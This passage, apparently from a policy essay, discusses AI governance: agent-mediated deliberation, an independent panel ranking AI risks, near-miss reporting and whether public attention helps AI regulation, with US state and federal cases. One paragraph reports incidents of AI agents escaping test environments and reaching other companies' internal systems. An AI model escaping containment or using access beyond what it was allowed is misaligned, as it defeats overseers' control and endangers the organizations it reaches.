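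In almost 6,000 further discussions among agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Arguing from logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Loud participants could therefore gain an advantage here too, unless organizers limit message length and stop people from instructing their agents to be stubborn. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to govern such systems.

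### Making agencies follow a risk ranking or explain why not

A published ranking could direct officials toward risks that few people write to them about. An independent panel would rank AI risks every year or two by expected harm and by how much of that harm regulation could prevent. Each agency would then either prioritize the top risks or publish its reasons for not doing so. Good reasons might include that another agency is responsible, that Congress hasn't granted the necessary authority, or that no known rule would work.

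American transportation law has a similar requirement for individual recommendations. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, recommends a safety measure to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. No such duty applied to the EPA's rankings of 1987 and 1990.

For AI, officials would have to explain why so few federal documents discuss in detail systems that pursue their own goals, a risk that experts in the MIT survey thought had a high chance of causing catastrophe. They might more easily explain the neglect of environmental harm, since older laws cover much of it. The Snohomish assembly's oversight board would apply the idea on a small scale, though only to AI that the county uses.

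This remedy would tie rules more closely to expected harm, sometimes against the majority's wishes. An agency could still depart from the ranking because of public opinion, but it would have to say so openly, and voters and legislators could judge whether the reason was good enough.

Explanations can become a formality, since agencies already answer many comments at length without changing anything and could do the same with a ranking. Companies and campaign groups would also lobby over who sits on the panel, and the panel might be as self-selected as the experts in existing surveys. Publishing broad groups of risks instead of an exact order would help, because the experts' margins of error overlap so much that the difference between first and third place means little.

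The panel would also need new evidence, and incident reports like those California requires from frontier developers could supply some. But a ranking based only on past harm would favor frequent harms. Reports of near misses, in which some safeguards failed but others held, could correct this.

Suppose an AI system faces 200 dangerous situations a year, and three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently. On average, all three fail together once every five years, and exactly two fail 5.4 times a year. An agency that collected only reports of disasters would probably receive none in the first year, while one that collected near misses would usually have several to study. But if a single flaw could defeat all three safeguards at once, near misses would make the system look safer than it is.

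Some AI near misses have already occurred. Anthis and colleagues mention numerous incidents in which groups of AI agents escaped test environments and gained access to outside companies' internal systems. Such reports bear on two risks that federal documents rarely cover in detail: AI pursuing its own goals and many AI systems interacting. The panel could use these reports to revise its ranking before anyone organizes a campaign.

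### Would less publicity help?

Some people who work on AI policy think public attention is a danger. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht argues that once an AI issue becomes highly salient, policy on it no longer depends on the merits. Because AI's effects are hard to trace, Leicht expects people to blame it for unemployment and cultural changes that have other causes. Politicians will tie AI to political goals they already have. In Leicht's view, how strict the rules are will then depend more on how voters feel about the economy than on what AI is doing.

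Leicht's main example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, two left-wing critics of corporate power. Some AI safety advocates welcomed their interest, but Leicht thinks the bill is too imprecise to make AI safer. A badly designed rule for frontier AI could do harm, for example by pushing companies to use powerful systems only inside their own labs, where the public has less influence over them. Leicht therefore wants experts and industry to settle such rules quietly, but would accept publicity for issues such as redistribution, where nothing will happen without it.

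If the experts have judged the risks well, this does better when measured by expected harm, but it gives the majority less influence. Leicht acknowledges the democratic objection and replies that elected representatives are entitled to work on a solution, which voters can judge at the next election.

The opposing argument is that companies benefit when the public isn't paying attention. Pepper Culpepper found this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of rules on corporate takeovers in four countries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They expect technology lobbyists and a sympathetic administration to decide policy unless there is mass mobilization, and they cite the AI Action Plan as an example.

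Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents to find out what would mobilize people. Messages about jobs and children showed the most potential to do so, and those about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers propose campaigning on everyday harms to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. Two of the four researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, and the test measured reactions to messages, not action. In a petition experiment by Battiston and colleagues, few of the people who promised to act did so.

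Recent American cases support parts of both arguments. Nobody has measured public attention to each case, so the second column of the table is a rough judgment.

| Case | Public attention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Modest, but with loud opposition from many groups | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Low | Passed, but milder than the bill the governor had vetoed |
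| Colorado's law on automated decisions, 2025–26 | Low | Delayed, then cut back |
| Companion chatbots, 2026 | High, after lawsuits by parents | 14 state laws in half a year |
| Local limits on data centers, 2026 | High | The industry lost 40 of 41 ballot measures |

Colorado is the best evidence for Culpepper's view. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* reports that consumer advocates strongly supported one version of the law at a public hearing, but that companies then influenced weekend negotiations by complaining about the duties it put on developers. Legislators then delayed the law.

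The next stage looks more like what Leicht recommends. A working group that included the head of the state's Chamber of Commerce kept meeting and agreed unanimously on a replacement, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. The quieter process did produce a compromise, though one that companies had reason to like. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, notes that the replacement removed many of the provisions that Elon Musk's company xAI was challenging in court. Low attention wasn't the only cause, since the negotiations took place under pressure from that lawsuit and from President Trump's executive order, according to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter.

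California's frontier law fits Leicht's argument better. Experts advised on it, few voters were following, and it gave developers precise duties they could carry out. But it followed a public fight over the vetoed bill, which may have convinced companies that some law was coming. Leicht accepts that the prospect of public anger can push industry to compromise, so quiet negotiation may work only when companies believe the alternative is worse for them.

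The defeat of the federal ban shows how publicity can block a proposal. Leicht notes that opponents ranged from Nashville artists to people who fear AI catastrophe, and that they only had to agree on what they disliked. They are now divided about what the law should require, which supports Leicht's claim that publicity works better for stopping policies than for designing them.

The chatbot laws are harder for Leicht to explain, because legislators wrote fairly specific requirements despite intense public attention. The laws also show a limit of Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy, since mobilizing people over one AI harm doesn't automatically produce rules on another. Concern for children led to laws about children, while frontier rules spread much more slowly.

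Leicht also recommends writing and testing proposals before an issue gets public attention, which would be useful even if Culpepper is right about quiet politics. Officials who already had a carefully drafted AI rule when a frightening incident happened could pass it instead of improvising, as the White House did after TWA Flight 800 crashed. Consumer groups and unions would need to help draft the rule, because its terms would be hard to change once legislators were in a hurry.
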